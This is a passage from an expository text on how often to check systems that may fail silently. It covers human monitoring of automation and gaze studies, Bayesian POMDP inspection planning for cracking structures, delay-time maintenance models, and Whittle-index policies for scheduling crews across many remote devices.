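which again either rises or falls steadily with T. The best plan is to follow the square-root rule if it gives an interval shorter than w, and otherwise never to look. If each unnoticed second costs 24 looks, the rule gives an interval of five seconds for the more reliable automation and 2.7 seconds for the less reliable. Reliability matters again. An experimenter who scores only misses and one who also scores reaction time are therefore setting different problems, with different optimal intervals.

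People also don't look at perfectly regular intervals. Suppose their looks come at random moments, at an average rate of r per second, and only misses count. A fault then escapes with probability exp(−rw), and the cost per second is kr + λL·exp(−rw). This is lowest when

r = ln(λLw/k) / w

provided that λLw is greater than k. Below that threshold, the best plan is again never to look. Above it, the best rate now depends on reliability, and the share of faults that the person misses at the best rate is k/(λLw). If a miss costs 60 looks, someone watching the more reliable automation should look every 14 seconds on average and will miss half the faults. With the less reliable automation, the same person should look about every five seconds and will miss one fault in seven. A detection rate of only 50% could therefore be the best that an irregular looker can do.

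Irregular looking is also inefficient, since catching 80% of ten-second faults takes a look every 12.5 seconds at fixed intervals but about every six seconds, on average, at random moments. We therefore can't infer from the detection rates in the complacency experiments how often people looked. A single look may also not have been enough. The pointers wavered constantly, so someone who saw one off-centre might have needed a second or two to decide whether it had really shifted.

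### Did the participants check too little?

The instructions in the 1992 experiment assigned no weight to tracking error or badly balanced fuel, so nobody in it knew how much a missed fault mattered. We therefore can't calculate the optimum for that experiment, but comparing the groups still gives us some evidence.

People with constant, less reliable automation had seven faults to find in every ten minutes. The variable group had seven in some blocks and two in others. The constant low-reliability group detected far fewer faults than the variable group, and the difference in fault rates can't explain this. If L and k were the same for both groups, the constant low-reliability group had at least as much reason to look, so at least one group was not looking optimally.

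The comparison alone doesn't identify which. The variable group might have been checking too much, as Sheridan and Rouse's participants did when long intervals were best. Parasuraman and colleagues provide some evidence against that. They found no significant difference between the groups in the other two tasks, tracking and fuel management, so the variable group seems to have caught its extra faults with little harm to the rest of its work. If checking interfered that little, the constant group should have done more of it. This is the experiment's best argument for calling the constant group complacent, but it isn't conclusive. With 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a small loss in tracking, and task scores don't measure mental effort.

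The single-task result fits the same account. When people have nothing else to do, they give up almost nothing by looking, so the ideal checker looks all the time, however reliable the automation is. The participants came close to doing this.

The constant group may also have had trouble learning how many faults it was missing. Someone who looks at the less reliable automation every 30 seconds will catch about a third of its seven faults, or between two and three in ten minutes. If that person forgets to allow for the faults that came and went between looks, this automation will seem about as good as the version that misses only two. The person would then see little reason to look more often. This might help explain why the two halves of the constant group performed alike, but the experiment did not test it.

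When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people using automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored it in a more "expensive" way but became more efficient over time. They concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring, since a complacent operator should not improve.

Their objection holds against Langer's idea of complacency, an attitude that hardens with repetition, but is weaker against complacency defined as checking less often than is optimal. A person who starts by checking far too little and gradually checks more is still checking too little for most of the session. A high cost by itself also doesn't show whether someone checks too often or too rarely. For the person in the table who looked every 20 seconds, the cost was above the minimum by the same proportion in both cases.

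This improvement is compatible with Bailey and Scerbo's finding that monitoring got worse with experience, because detection can fall while efficiency rises. Suppose a miss is as bad as 15 looks, and total loss is the number of looks plus the loss from misses. Someone who has been looking every 20 seconds and then stops altogether goes from catching half the faults to catching none, but their total loss falls from 4.5 to 3. An experimenter who measured only detection would report a decline, even though performance measured by total loss had improved.

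When failures are very rare, the case for looking can be weak. Suppose a single ten-second fault occurs during a 90-minute flight. Looking is worthwhile only if missing the fault is more than 540 times as bad as making one look. In an airliner, a miss could easily be far worse than that. In a laboratory, a participant loses almost nothing by missing the fault and may reasonably attend to the flying task instead. Performance in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how the same person would monitor a real aircraft, unless habits learned under low stakes carry over to high ones.

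### What people's glances follow

The calculations so far assume that people schedule each look. Eye-tracking shows that glances have other causes too. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) repeated Senders's 1960s experiments with 86 students instead of five. The students watched seven 90-second videos of six dials and pressed the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. The pointers' bandwidths ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 cycles per second.

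The results closely matched Senders's own six-dial data, but those data had never fitted his rule of 2W looks a second very well. In his first experiment, with four dials, the number of looks a second was 0.05 + 2.44W. With six dials it was 0.18 + 0.61W, and for the students in the replication it was roughly 0.20 + 0.64W. The students looked at the slowest dial about every four and a half seconds, although the rule required a look only every 17 seconds. They looked at the fastest about every two seconds, half as often as the rule required.

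Part of the shortfall was unavoidable, because the rule calls for 2.4 looks a second across all six dials and the students managed about two. They may also have needed fewer looks than the rule calls for. A person who can read a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only W looks a second at each dial, which would lower the total to 1.2. But by that standard, the students over-watched the slowest dial even more. Senders suspected that people forget what a slow dial showed and look again to refresh their memory.

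The position of the dials also mattered. The slope of glances against bandwidth was 1.00 when the fast dials were in the middle of the display and 0.44 when they were at the corners. Fast dials at the corners took more eye movement to reach, so the students looked at them less and at the slow dials in the middle more. In the inspection models, this change in layout corresponds to a change in k.

Modern equipment also allowed Eisma and colleagues to compare each glance with the pointer's position and speed at that moment, which Senders could not do. The students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more often at fast-moving pointers. So they looked where something seemed about to happen, as is sensible for check-readers, rather than sampling on a fixed timetable.

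A silent failure offers no such cue, because the display still looks normal, as the *Royal Majesty*'s main console did. The students' results on their worst dial are a hint of the problem. They caught about half of all crossings, but only 31% on the slowest dial, against at least 47% on each of the others. A press counted as correct if it came within half a second before or after the crossing, so each crossing was in effect a fault that lasted one second. The formula w/T predicts that a person who looks every four and a half seconds will catch about 22% of such faults, and that one who looks every two seconds will catch about 50%. Both predictions are roughly right, although the fit may be partly luck. Crossings came about once a second across the six dials, so some presses meant for one dial probably counted as hits on another.

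The slowest dial therefore received almost four times as many looks as Senders's rule requires and still had the lowest detection rate. The rule gives the number of looks needed to reconstruct a signal, which is too few to catch brief events.

None of this shows whether the students divided their glances well, because every dial was equally important and a missed crossing had no stated penalty. SEEV, an influential model of visual attention, combines salience, effort, expectancy and value. The replication varied effort and expectancy and used the pointers' movements to study salience, but it left out value. Glance counts alone can't establish how valuable an instrument is. Paul Fitts, who studied pilots' eye movements during landings, took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Moray later suggested that pilots may have looked most at the instruments that moved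 fastest. Nobody could check this because Fitts had not recorded the instruments' readings.

Eisma and colleagues also describe experiments by Fleetwood that did give participants different numbers of points for different dials and, in some conditions, made them wait before viewing a new one. Both the points and the waits affected how long people looked at the dials. This suggests that people adjust their looking to the time it takes and to what they lose by missing something, but each experiment had only five participants, and the adjustments people make may not be the best ones.

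### Gaze, reliability and trust

If people look at automated displays according to their failure rates, they should look more at the less reliable ones. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) tested this with 96 people who simultaneously watched three displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They divided their attention about equally among the displays, and their detection of failures hardly varied with reliability. They did worse under high workload.

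If each display handled the same number of events, the worst would fail six times as often as the best, so the square-root rule would give it about 2.4 times as many looks. Equal attention would be a mistake under that rule, but it would be right if faults passed quickly and misses were serious, because the duration of a fault would then set the interval between looks. People who had never worked out which display was worst might also look at them all equally often. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would need to vary how long faults last and tell participants how serious a miss is.

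In the same experiment, participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm prompts the person to examine the display, but a miss does not, so detecting a miss depends more on the person deciding to look.

Researchers often use gaze to measure trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of such methods, gives the usual reasoning that someone who looks at the automation more often trusts it less. It also warns that measures based on the pattern of eye movements have given inconsistent results. Even where looking less does reflect more trust, that doesn't make the trust a fault. Bailey found that trust rose with reliability, as it should when people pay attention to how well the automation works.

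Gaze transition entropy measures how unpredictable a person's eye movements are. It is low if we can guess which display someone will look at next from the one they are looking at now. In *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024) favour it because the share of time spent on each display doesn't capture the movements between them. They used a later version of the simulation that Parasuraman used, and found that entropy fell when the joystick task needed more continuous attention. In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) reanalysed eye movements from the same kind of simulation and found that gaze was more random among people who trusted the automation's performance more. They found no such link with trust in how the automation works or in its purpose.

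The correlation could mean that trust lets people drop a fixed checking routine, or that both depend on something else, such as how hard a person finds the joystick task. It is little evidence of whether anyone checked often enough, because the measure leaves out time. A person who strictly alternates between the joystick task and the meters has an entropy of zero whether they look at the meters every five seconds or every 50. Looking every five seconds would catch every ten-second fault, but looking every 50 would catch only about one in five.

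The share of time spent looking has a similar weakness. Someone who glances at the meters for one second in every ten catches every ten-second fault, while someone who studies them for six seconds once a minute catches about a quarter, although both spend 10% of their time looking.

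## A deteriorating structure: checking by the estimated chance of failure

Waves load and unload a steel joint on an offshore platform millions of times. A crack grows over the years, and the joint fails only when the crack has gone all the way through. Inspectors can find the crack before then, but they can also miss it. The models for the generator and the flight simulator assume instead that a system is either working or failed and that an inspection always shows which.

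Engineers can plan such inspections with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of sequential choice in which the true state is hidden. In *Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Components*, Morato, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2020) use one to model a component with a growing crack. The states are the possible crack sizes, and the largest count as failure. The actions are to leave the component alone, inspect it or repair it. An observation is an inspection result, such as "crack detected", and its probability depends on the crack's true size. Inspections, repairs and failures each have a cost.

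Nobody can see the state, so the planner keeps a belief, which here means a probability for every crack size. The planner updates it in two steps. The first is to work out how the crack may have grown since the last decision. The second is to apply Bayes's rule to any new observation, which raises the probability of the states that make the observation likely:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

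Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, a is the action, o is the observation and s′ is the new state. The sum runs over all old states, and the planner rescales the results so they add up to one.

The belief is all the planner needs to remember. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information*, call it a "sufficient statistic", because it contains everything in the history of actions and observations that bears on later decisions. A policy therefore only has to assign an action to each belief. The best policy achieves the lowest expected cost from belief b onwards, V(b), which satisfies

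V(b) = min over a of [c(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′)]

where c(b, a) is the expected immediate cost and γ is a discount factor for later costs. An inspection always adds to the immediate cost. It can pay for itself only through the second term, by producing results that change what the planner does later.

### When the belief only measures time

Suppose a machine is either working or failed, it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and checks are perfect. A check that finds the machine working resets the belief, the estimated chance that it has failed, to zero. If no other evidence arrives, the belief rises to 1 − exp(−λt) after t hours, so it depends only on the time since the last check. For the machine that fails on average once in 1,000 hours, checking whenever the belief reaches 2% means checking about every 20 hours.

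The best threshold is about λT, which by the square-root rule equals √(2kλ/u), so it differs between machines. For a machine 100 times as reliable, the best threshold is 0.2%. A supervisor who waited for 2% would check that machine far too rarely, just as one who used the 1% ceiling on unavailability would.

Checking once the estimated chance of failure reaches a threshold is no longer equivalent to checking at a fixed interval if checks can miss failures, damage develops in stages, or evidence arrives between checks.

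### Checks that miss failures

Suppose the belief is 10%, and a check misses 30% of failures but never raises a false alarm. The chance that the machine has failed and the check misses it is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, and the chance that the machine is working is 0.90. After a clean result, the belief is 0.03/0.93, or about 3.2%. This is still above 2%, so the checker should check again at once. A second clean result would lower the belief to about 1%, if misses are independent from one check to the next.

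Fallible checks shorten the best interval. If each check misses a failure with probability m, the failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average before the first check, and then for a further m/(1 − m) intervals. With the same approximations as before, the best interval is

T = √(2k/(λu)) · √((1 − m)/(1 + m))

For m = 0.3, this reduces the interval from 20 hours to about 15, while the best belief threshold rises only from 2.0% to 2.1%. The interval is shorter because a clean check now leaves some doubt, so the belief takes less time to return to the threshold. When the machine is known to be working, such as just after a repair, the belief takes about 21 hours to reach the threshold, so the first check should come later than it would on a regular 15-hour schedule.

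Repeating a check helps much less if the misses have a common cause. An inspector who doesn't recognise a fault the first time may not recognise it the fifth time either. The *Royal Majesty*'s hourly fixes, all taken from the GPS itself, are an extreme case. Because m was 1, no number of fixes should have changed the officers' belief.

Parmigiani (1996), in *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections*, derived the exact optimal schedule for any failure distribution when tests are fallible and take time. Raz modelled a system that operates in discrete time and has error-prone inspections. In that model, the cost changed little with the interval near the minimum, so choosing a slightly wrong interval seems to add little cost even when checks are unreliable, as under the square-root rule.

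False alarms matter too, especially when failures are rare. Suppose a check detects 70% of failures but gives a false alarm on 5% of working machines. If the estimated chance of failure is 2% before the check, an alarm raises it to only 22%. A second, independent alarm raises it to 80%. Checking again before an expensive repair can therefore save money.

*Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (Ozekici and Pliska, 1991) uses dynamic programming to find the best times to test in a model that allows for false positives and false negatives and is suited to medical screening. *Cost effective scheduling of imperfect inspections in systems with hidden failures* (Levitin, Xing and Huang, 2019) does the same for missions in which a positive result leads the operator to abort and start a rescue. Each extra check adds a chance that a false positive will end the mission needlessly, so checks can be too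 frequent even when they are free.

### Defects that give warning

People usually notice at once when a structure collapses or a production line stops, but they may miss the defect that comes first. The delay time is the time between when an inspection could first reveal a defect and when that defect causes a failure. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* traces the concept to Christer's 1976 work on building maintenance.

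The delay time depends on who is looking. In Wang's example, a car's exhaust collapses because a support bracket has corroded. The driver gets almost no warning, but a mechanic looking under the car could have seen the corrosion weeks or months earlier. If the exhaust's bolts work loose instead, the driver may feel the vibration for days.

Let defects arise at a rate λ, and let F(t) be the probability that a defect causes a failure within time t. If perfect inspections every T hours remove all the defects present, the expected number of failures between inspections is

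λ ∫₀ᵀ F(t) dt

Suppose a defect is as likely to cause a failure in one hour as in the next, with a mean delay of h hours. For short intervals, the integral makes the expected number of failures about λT²/(2h). If each failure costs c, the best interval is then about

T = √(2kh/(λc))

This is the square-root rule with u replaced by c/h, the expected loss per hour from leaving a defect in place. Making the warning time four times as long doubles the best interval.

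The answer changes if every defect takes exactly h hours to cause a failure. Inspecting every h hours then catches every defect. This is the same problem as the ten-second faults in the flight simulator, where the best plan was to look once per fault lifetime or never. Wang notes that reliability-centred maintenance, a method for planning industrial upkeep, assumes a constant warning time, whereas Christer's delay time is random.

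Wang also works through an example with imperfect inspections. A plant develops two defects a day, and a defect causes a failure after about 33 days on average. An inspection and a failure each stop the plant for 30 minutes, and an inspection finds 70% of the defects present. Wang concludes from a graph that weekly inspections are best. According to the formula, downtime is lowest when the interval is nearer five days, although weekly inspections increase it by only about 6%. With perfect inspections, the best interval would be about six days. Wang reports that case studies of the model have given almost no support to the assumption that inspections are perfect.

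Sung (2012) showed in *Cost optimization of imperfect non-periodic inspections in a delay-time model* that evenly spaced inspections are best over a fixed period if the inspections are perfect and defects arise at a constant rate. For inspections that can miss defects, Sung proposes adjusting the inspection times one by one, which may not produce the best overall schedule.

Warning signs can also come after a failure. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* considers a system that fails silently and shows symptoms only later, so that the checker can either inspect it or wait. Waiting is sometimes cheaper. Suppose symptoms are equally likely to appear in any hour after a failure, take s hours on average, and never escape notice. Scheduled checks are then worth making only if

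s > √(k/(λu))

The owner of the machine that fails once in 1,000 hours should not schedule any checks if its failures tend to reveal themselves in less than about 14 hours.

Some systems have a sensor that provides evidence between checks, but the sensor can also wear out. In *Optimal maintenance policies for a safety-critical system and its deteriorating sensor*, van Oosterom, Maillart and Kharoufeh (2017) used a POMDP to decide when to inspect the system fully and when to replace the sensor. They proved that the best policy has a threshold structure, and their numerical examples show the benefit of coordinating maintenance of the system and sensor.

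### The POMDP against simpler rules

Morato and colleagues tested how much the full model saves. The crack in their component starts at an average depth of 1 mm, and the component fails if the crack exceeds 20 mm, the thickness of the plate, during its 30-year service life. An inspection detects a crack of d millimetres with probability 1 − exp(−d/8), which is about 12% for a 1 mm crack and 63% for an 8 mm crack. The model also tracks the crack's growth rate and the time left, so it has 14,880 states.

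They compared the POMDP with two rules of the kind that engineers commonly use. One is to inspect at fixed intervals. The other is to inspect when the probability of failure within the year reaches a threshold. Under both rules, engineers repair the component whenever an inspection detects a crack. Morato and colleagues chose the best interval and the best threshold for each set of costs. These are the expected costs over the component's life:

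| Cost of an inspection / repair / failure | POMDP | Best fixed interval | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 100 / 10,000 | 58.35 | 69.17 (every 4 years) | 65.62 |
| 1 / 50 / 1,000 | 12.45 | 17.06 (every 11 years) | 16.69 |
| 1 / 10 / 100 | 2.25 | 2.25 (no inspections) | 2.25 (no inspections) |

When failures cost the least, the best plan is never to inspect, so all three policies cost the same. In one of the other two cases, the fixed interval costs 18% more than the POMDP and the threshold costs 12% more. In the other, where a repair costs 50 times as much as an inspection, they cost 37% and 34% more. Switching from a fixed interval to a threshold therefore recovers only part of the loss, and very little of it when repairs are that expensive.

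With those costs, much of the loss came from how the simpler rules handled detections. A detected crack may be too small to cause a failure within 30 years, so repairing it is often a waste. Under the POMDP policy, engineers sometimes inspected again after a detection and might not repair the component if the second inspection found nothing. Morato and colleagues then changed the simpler rules so that engineers repaired the component only after two detections in a row. In simulations, this reduced the excess cost from 31% to 14% for the fixed interval and from 32% to 7% for the threshold. The best fixed interval also fell from 11 years to five, because each inspection was now less likely to lead to an unnecessary repair.

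In a more detailed version of the problem, Morato and colleagues added a more informative inspection at twice the price and a minor repair at a fifth of the price of a full one. The POMDP used a mixture of the available inspections and repairs, but its cost fell only slightly, to 12.26. The simpler rules cost between 11% and 47% more. The best of them was to repair when the expected crack size, given the evidence so far, exceeded 4 mm, so it also used the belief.

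Static rules also did worse than the optimal policy in *Probabilistic Hazard Analysis Framework with Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), a study of deteriorating civil infrastructure. One rule led to too much maintenance and another to too little. A third balanced the costs better but still did worse than the optimal policy, because its thresholds stayed fixed as the system aged.

Bismut and Straub (2021), in *Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems*, are more favourable to simple rules. They cite earlier studies of single components in which regular inspections, or a fixed threshold on the probability of failure, cost nearly as little as the optimal policy. They also note that a large structure can have 10¹⁰⁰ or more states, too many for the usual POMDP methods. *Branching out* (2026), on replacing parts in a system that fails if any part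 fails, likewise searches among rules with a few adjustable parameters instead of all possible policies.

Bismut and Straub's example is a steel frame for an offshore wind turbine, with 22 places where cracks can form. The best rule they found was to inspect nine of these places every seven years. If the first inspection found no damage, the best interval from then on rose to nine years. Changing the interval and the rule's other settings at that point reduced the expected remaining cost from 16.9 to 15.9, or about 6%. They suggest that the saving was small because a clean result was already likely under the model, and that a surprising result would have changed the plan more.

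These findings are compatible. A simple rule can come close to the optimum if it includes a sensible response to each result, and Morato and colleagues' figures show how much it can lose otherwise. Their comparison may overstate the POMDP's advantage, because they tested it on the same model of crack growth that they used to compute it. Engineers who have the growth rate wrong might save less.

### Operators who skip scheduled checks

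Counting an operator's checks against a schedule can mislead an investigator if the operator has other evidence of failure. Suppose an operator works next to a machine that should ordinarily be checked every 20 hours, and would hear a change in its sound about 20 hours after a failure, on average. Under the earlier assumptions about symptoms, the best interval is then about 34 hours. If the change would usually be audible within ten hours, the operator should make no scheduled checks. An investigator who knew only the 20-hour schedule would call this operator complacent, even though the operator was following the better policy.

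Evidence can also make a check due early. Five hours after a clean check, the estimated chance that the machine has failed is about 0.5%. If the operator then hears a noise that is four times as likely from a failed machine as from a working one, that estimate rises to about 2%, and the operator should check now instead of in 15 hours.

The belief model therefore gives grounds to criticize conduct that no inspection interval covers, such as the second officer's inaction on the *Royal Majesty* when lookouts reported red lights. If he had thought there was only a 1% chance that the ship was off its track, and that such lights were 100 times as likely if it was off track as if it was on track, the report should have raised his estimate to about 50%. He should then have compared the GPS with the Loran-C immediately.

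A cue justifies postponing a check only if a failure would probably have changed it. For example, an operator who skipped checks because the display looked normal had good reason to do so if a failure would have changed the display.

A fair standard doesn't require an operator to keep track of 14,880 probabilities, which would be unreasonable. In Morato and colleagues' example, a threshold combined with the habit of confirming a detection came within 7% of the optimum, and they acknowledge that an experienced operator might have thought of that habit unaided.

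It is harder to establish whether an operator who skipped checks was reading cues. If so, the checks should cluster after warning signs, and failures should not go unnoticed for long. A machine that fails once in 1,000 hours would take about 10,000 hours to produce ten failures, so an investigator may have to rely mainly on the timing of the checks. Judging the timing requires a record of what the operator saw and heard, and an estimate of how likely each cue was with and without a failure. Someone who makes that estimate after an accident knows that the machine had failed, and may overrate how clear the warning was.

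## A pool of remote devices and few inspectors: which to check next

Electricity companies pay some customers to use less power when demand is high. When the company sends a signal, an automated device on the customer's premises turns down the equipment attached to it. In the mid-2010s most of these devices could receive a signal but not reply, so the company had no direct way to learn that one had stopped working. Abad and Iyengar (2014), in *A near-optimal maintenance policy for automated DR devices*, cite estimates that unnoticed failures make such programmes 20% to 30% less effective. For a company with a million customers, a tenth of them enrolled, the lost revenue is about $1.7 million.

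Companies usually dealt with the problem by sending crews round at regular intervals. But a company with 100,000 devices has few crews, and a visit to one device delays visits to the others. The schedules for a generator or a steel joint give the best time to check a single system, but not which of many systems an inspector should check next.

### One device with a noisy meter

Abad and Iyengar start with an example of a single device. When it works, it saves the company 1 each time it responds to a signal, and it has a 5% chance of failing before the next signal. A crew's visit costs 3 and always leaves the device working. Between visits, the company has only the readings from the customer's electricity meter, ten for each hour-long event. A working device should lower the readings, but the customer's consumption also varies for other reasons. After each event, the company uses Bayes's rule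 to update its belief about whether the device works, as engineers do after inspecting a joint for cracks.

The best policy is to send a crew once the chance that the device is working drops to a threshold. That threshold is about 16% when the random fluctuations are as large as the expected drop in consumption. A company that ignored the meter should visit every 18 events, when the device still has a 40% chance of working. The company that reads the meter waits until it is more confident of a failure, because waiting for one more event costs at most 1 and brings ten more readings, while an unnecessary visit costs 3.

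The threshold policy's expected profit was at least 25% higher than the best timetable's when the fluctuations were 1.78 times the expected drop, and at least 34% higher when they were 0.56 times the expected drop. A real company would probably gain less, because these figures are for a company that knows the failure rate and the size of the fluctuations.

### From one device to many

A company could in principle treat the whole pool as one decision problem, but a large pool has far too many combinations of beliefs about its devices for a computer to work through. Abad and Iyengar rounded the belief about each device to a whole percentage, which leaves 101 possible values. A pool of 100 devices then has more than 10²⁰⁰ combinations.

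In the multi-armed bandit problem, an older problem of this kind, someone repeatedly chooses one of several projects to work on, and each project changes only while someone is working on it. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, recounts how Gittins and Jones found a simple solution. They gave each project a number, or index, that depends only on that project's own state, and proved that always choosing the project with the highest index is optimal.

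Devices in customers' homes can break before a crew visits. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle extended the bandit problem to projects that keep changing when nobody attends to them, and called them restless bandits. His examples included aircraft tracking enemy submarines, which move whether or not an aircraft is overhead. He also allowed several projects to receive attention at once.

Restlessness makes the problem much harder, and choosing by an index is no longer optimal in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, even when every project changes fully predictably. This means that finding the best policy is at least as hard as any problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows an efficient method for such problems, and few computer scientists expect one to exist.

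### Whittle's price on checks

Whittle looked for a good policy instead of the best one. Suppose there are N devices and enough crews for M visits in each period. He first relaxed the limit so that visits only had to average M per period. The company could then make 2M visits in one period and none in the next. The best solution to this easier problem is at least as good as the best solution to the real one, so it can also be used to judge practical policies.

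The next step replaces the average limit with a price for each check. The higher the price, the fewer visits the company will want, and at the right price it wants an average of exactly M per period. Whittle described the price as a subsidy for leaving a device alone, which has the same effect on the choice.

Once every check has a price, the company can work out the best policy for each device separately, using that price as the check cost k. This turns one problem with 10²⁰⁰ states into 100 problems with 101 states each.

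The last step restores the actual limit of M visits in every period. For each device, the company finds the price per check at which checking now and leaving it are equally good, given the device's current state. This price is the device's Whittle index. A device with a high index is worth checking even when checks are expensive, so the company sends its crews to the M devices with the highest indices. The crews could also be human operators who supervise several machines.

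The method works only if each device has a single price at which the owner is indifferent between checking it now and not, and some don't. Suppose checking a device now would interrupt work worth 5. If the owner waits for a quieter time, the fault will have spread and will take three checks to fix. If the owner never checks the device, the loss is 20. At a price of k per check, the three plans cost 5 + k, 3k and 20. Waiting is best when k is below 2.5, checking now is best between 2.5 and 15, and never checking is best above 15. Raising the price from 2 to 3 makes the owner check now instead of later, because one check now avoids three later. The owner is indifferent about checking now at both 2.5 and 15, so no single number ranks the device.

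Indexability rules this out. A device is indexable if the set of states in which one would check it only shrinks as the price of checking rises. Whittle wrote in 1988 that nobody knew any simple conditions that guarantee indexability. Researchers have since found some, but they often have to prove indexability for one type of problem at a time.

Earlier results on machine maintenance did not cover demand-response devices, so Abad and Iyengar supplied a proof. They first showed that the beliefs at which a visit is worthwhile form an unbroken range. If any visit is worthwhile, this range includes certainty that the device has failed, because a company that wouldn't send a crew to a device it knows is broken has no reason to send one to a device that may be working. They then showed that raising the price can only narrow the range.

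### The index of a device that fails silently

The index has a simple formula when no evidence arrives between checks. Suppose a device fails with probability p in each period, loses u per period while broken and works again after every check. In the jth period after a check, the expected loss is

D(j) = u(1 − (1 − p)ʲ)

If someone checks the device every n periods at a price of k, the average cost per period is

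[k + D(0) + D(1) + … + D(n − 1)] / n

When n periods have passed, the inspector can check now or wait one more period, which adds an expected loss of D(n). Waiting leaves the average cost unchanged if D(n) equals that average. Sheridan's rule for a supervisor who samples a process has the same form, with payoffs in place of losses. Solving for the price gives the index:

W(n) = n·D(n) − [D(0) + D(1) + … + D(n − 1)]

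This result agrees with a general formula that Akbarzadeh and Mahajan (2021) proved for discounted costs in *Two families of indexable partially observable restless bandits and Whittle index computation*, though the derivation here is not theirs. In their formula, the index is the extra loss from waiting one more period, divided by the resulting reduction in the number of checks.

While failures are rare, D(j) is close to puj and the index is roughly

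W(n) ≈ pun²/2

Setting this equal to k gives n = √(2k/(pu)), which is the square-root rule with p as the failure rate. The index always rises with n, so a higher price means a longer wait before the next check, and the device is indexable.

For a single machine, somebody has to supply k. In a large pool, the number of crews determines it. Device i needs a check every √(2k/(pᵢuᵢ)) periods, and the checks must add up to M per period, so

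√(2k) = [√(p₁u₁) + √(p₂u₂) + … + √(p_N u_N)] / M

If the company doubles its crews, it can halve every interval, and the price of a check falls to a quarter. The price reflects only the value of visiting other devices, so any direct cost of a visit, such as fuel, must be added.

### Three devices and four rules

An inspector has time to check one of these three devices now:

| Device | Failure probability per period (p) | Loss per period while broken (u) | Periods since last check (n) | Chance it has failed | Expected loss this period | Approximate index |
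|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 5 | 10 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.0001 | 100 | 8 | 0.08% | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 6 | 6% | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The exact indices are 0.27, 0.36 and 0.20, which give the same order. Device B comes first, although it is the most reliable of the three and almost certainly working. Device C is about 70 times as likely as B to have failed, but it comes last.

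A myopic rule, which counts only the immediate expected gain, would also put B first, but it would rank C ahead of A. The index reverses them because it also counts how long the benefit of a check lasts. A check on C removes an expected loss of 0.06, which built up over six periods and will take another six to return. A check on A removes slightly less, but that loss will take ten periods to return. The approximate index is the current expected loss multiplied by half the time since the last check.

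An even simpler way to apply the index is to rank devices by the fraction of their own best interval that has passed. This gives the same order because the index grows with the square of n and equals k when a check is due. When k is 1, the best intervals are about 20 periods for A and 14 each for B and C. A is 50% of the way through its interval, B is 57% and C is 42%. Changing k would change all three percentages by the same factor, so the order would stay the same.

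To see what the ranking is worth, imagine a pool with 100 devices of each type and enough crews for 30 checks per period. The price of a check is then about 0.41, so none of the three devices in the table is due yet. With 40 checks per period, the price would be 0.23, and A and B would be due but C would not. The next table compares four rules at 30 checks per period, using the approximation for rare failures:

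| Which device to check next | Interval for A | Interval for B | Interval for C | Expected loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Whittle index | 12.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 12.2 |
| Longest since last check | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Greatest expected loss now (myopic) | 16.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Most likely to have failed | 37 | 370 | 3.7 | 196 |

Always checking the device that is most likely to have failed costs about 16 times as much as following the index, because the crews spend nearly all their time on C, whose failures matter least. The myopic rule does no better than a simple rotation, and under the approximation for rare failures the two always cost the same, because the myopic rule checks the risky devices too often by as much as the rotation checks them too rarely.

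The index saves only about 2% here because the values of pu differ by at most a factor of two. If half the devices had a pu 100 times that of the other half, a rotation or the myopic rule would cost 67% more than the index. With identical devices, all four rules select the device that has gone longest without a check. *Indexability and whittle index for restless bandit problems involving reset processes* (Liu, Weber and Zhao, 2011) proved that the index policy is optimal for identical processes in a class of problems where attending to a process resets it.

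Akbarzadeh and Mahajan's simulations of machine maintenance also show modest savings over the myopic rule. Their machines wear out through 20 stages, and nobody can see how worn a machine is. Replacement machines may have manufacturing faults, and the service worker sees a replacement's state at installation in one version of the model but never in the other. With 20 to 60 machines and one or five workers, the index policy cost between 0.2% and 15% less than the myopic one. The savings were smallest with five workers and 20 machines, when both rules often chose the same machines, and largest with one worker who could see each replacement's state.

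### How close the index comes to the best policy

The index policy is a heuristic, and its distance from the optimum is hard to measure for large pools because nobody can compute the optimum. Akbarzadeh and Mahajan computed it for three machines and one worker, and the index policy matched it in every case they tried. In *Partially observable restless bandits with restarts*, a shorter account of the version in which the worker sees the replacement's state, the index policy's cost was within 0.5% of the optimum. Tests on three machines establish little about a pool of thousands.

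Whittle conjectured that as N and M grow in proportion, the index policy's average performance per device approaches the optimum. Niño-Mora reports that Weber and Weiss showed this is not always true. In a huge pool of identical devices, chance variations average out, and a differential equation describes how the shares of devices in each state change under the policy. The conjecture holds if those shares settle at the same equilibrium wherever they start. If they don't settle, the pool might swing between periods with too many urgent devices and periods with too few.

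Weber and Weiss proved that the shares always settle for projects with three states, but this condition is usually hard to check. Their proof does not cover a device whose state is the time since its last check, because that time can take many more than three values. Later researchers devised other policies with stronger guarantees. Brown and Smith, for example, found index policies whose total shortfall grows no faster than √N, so the shortfall per device shrinks as the pool grows.

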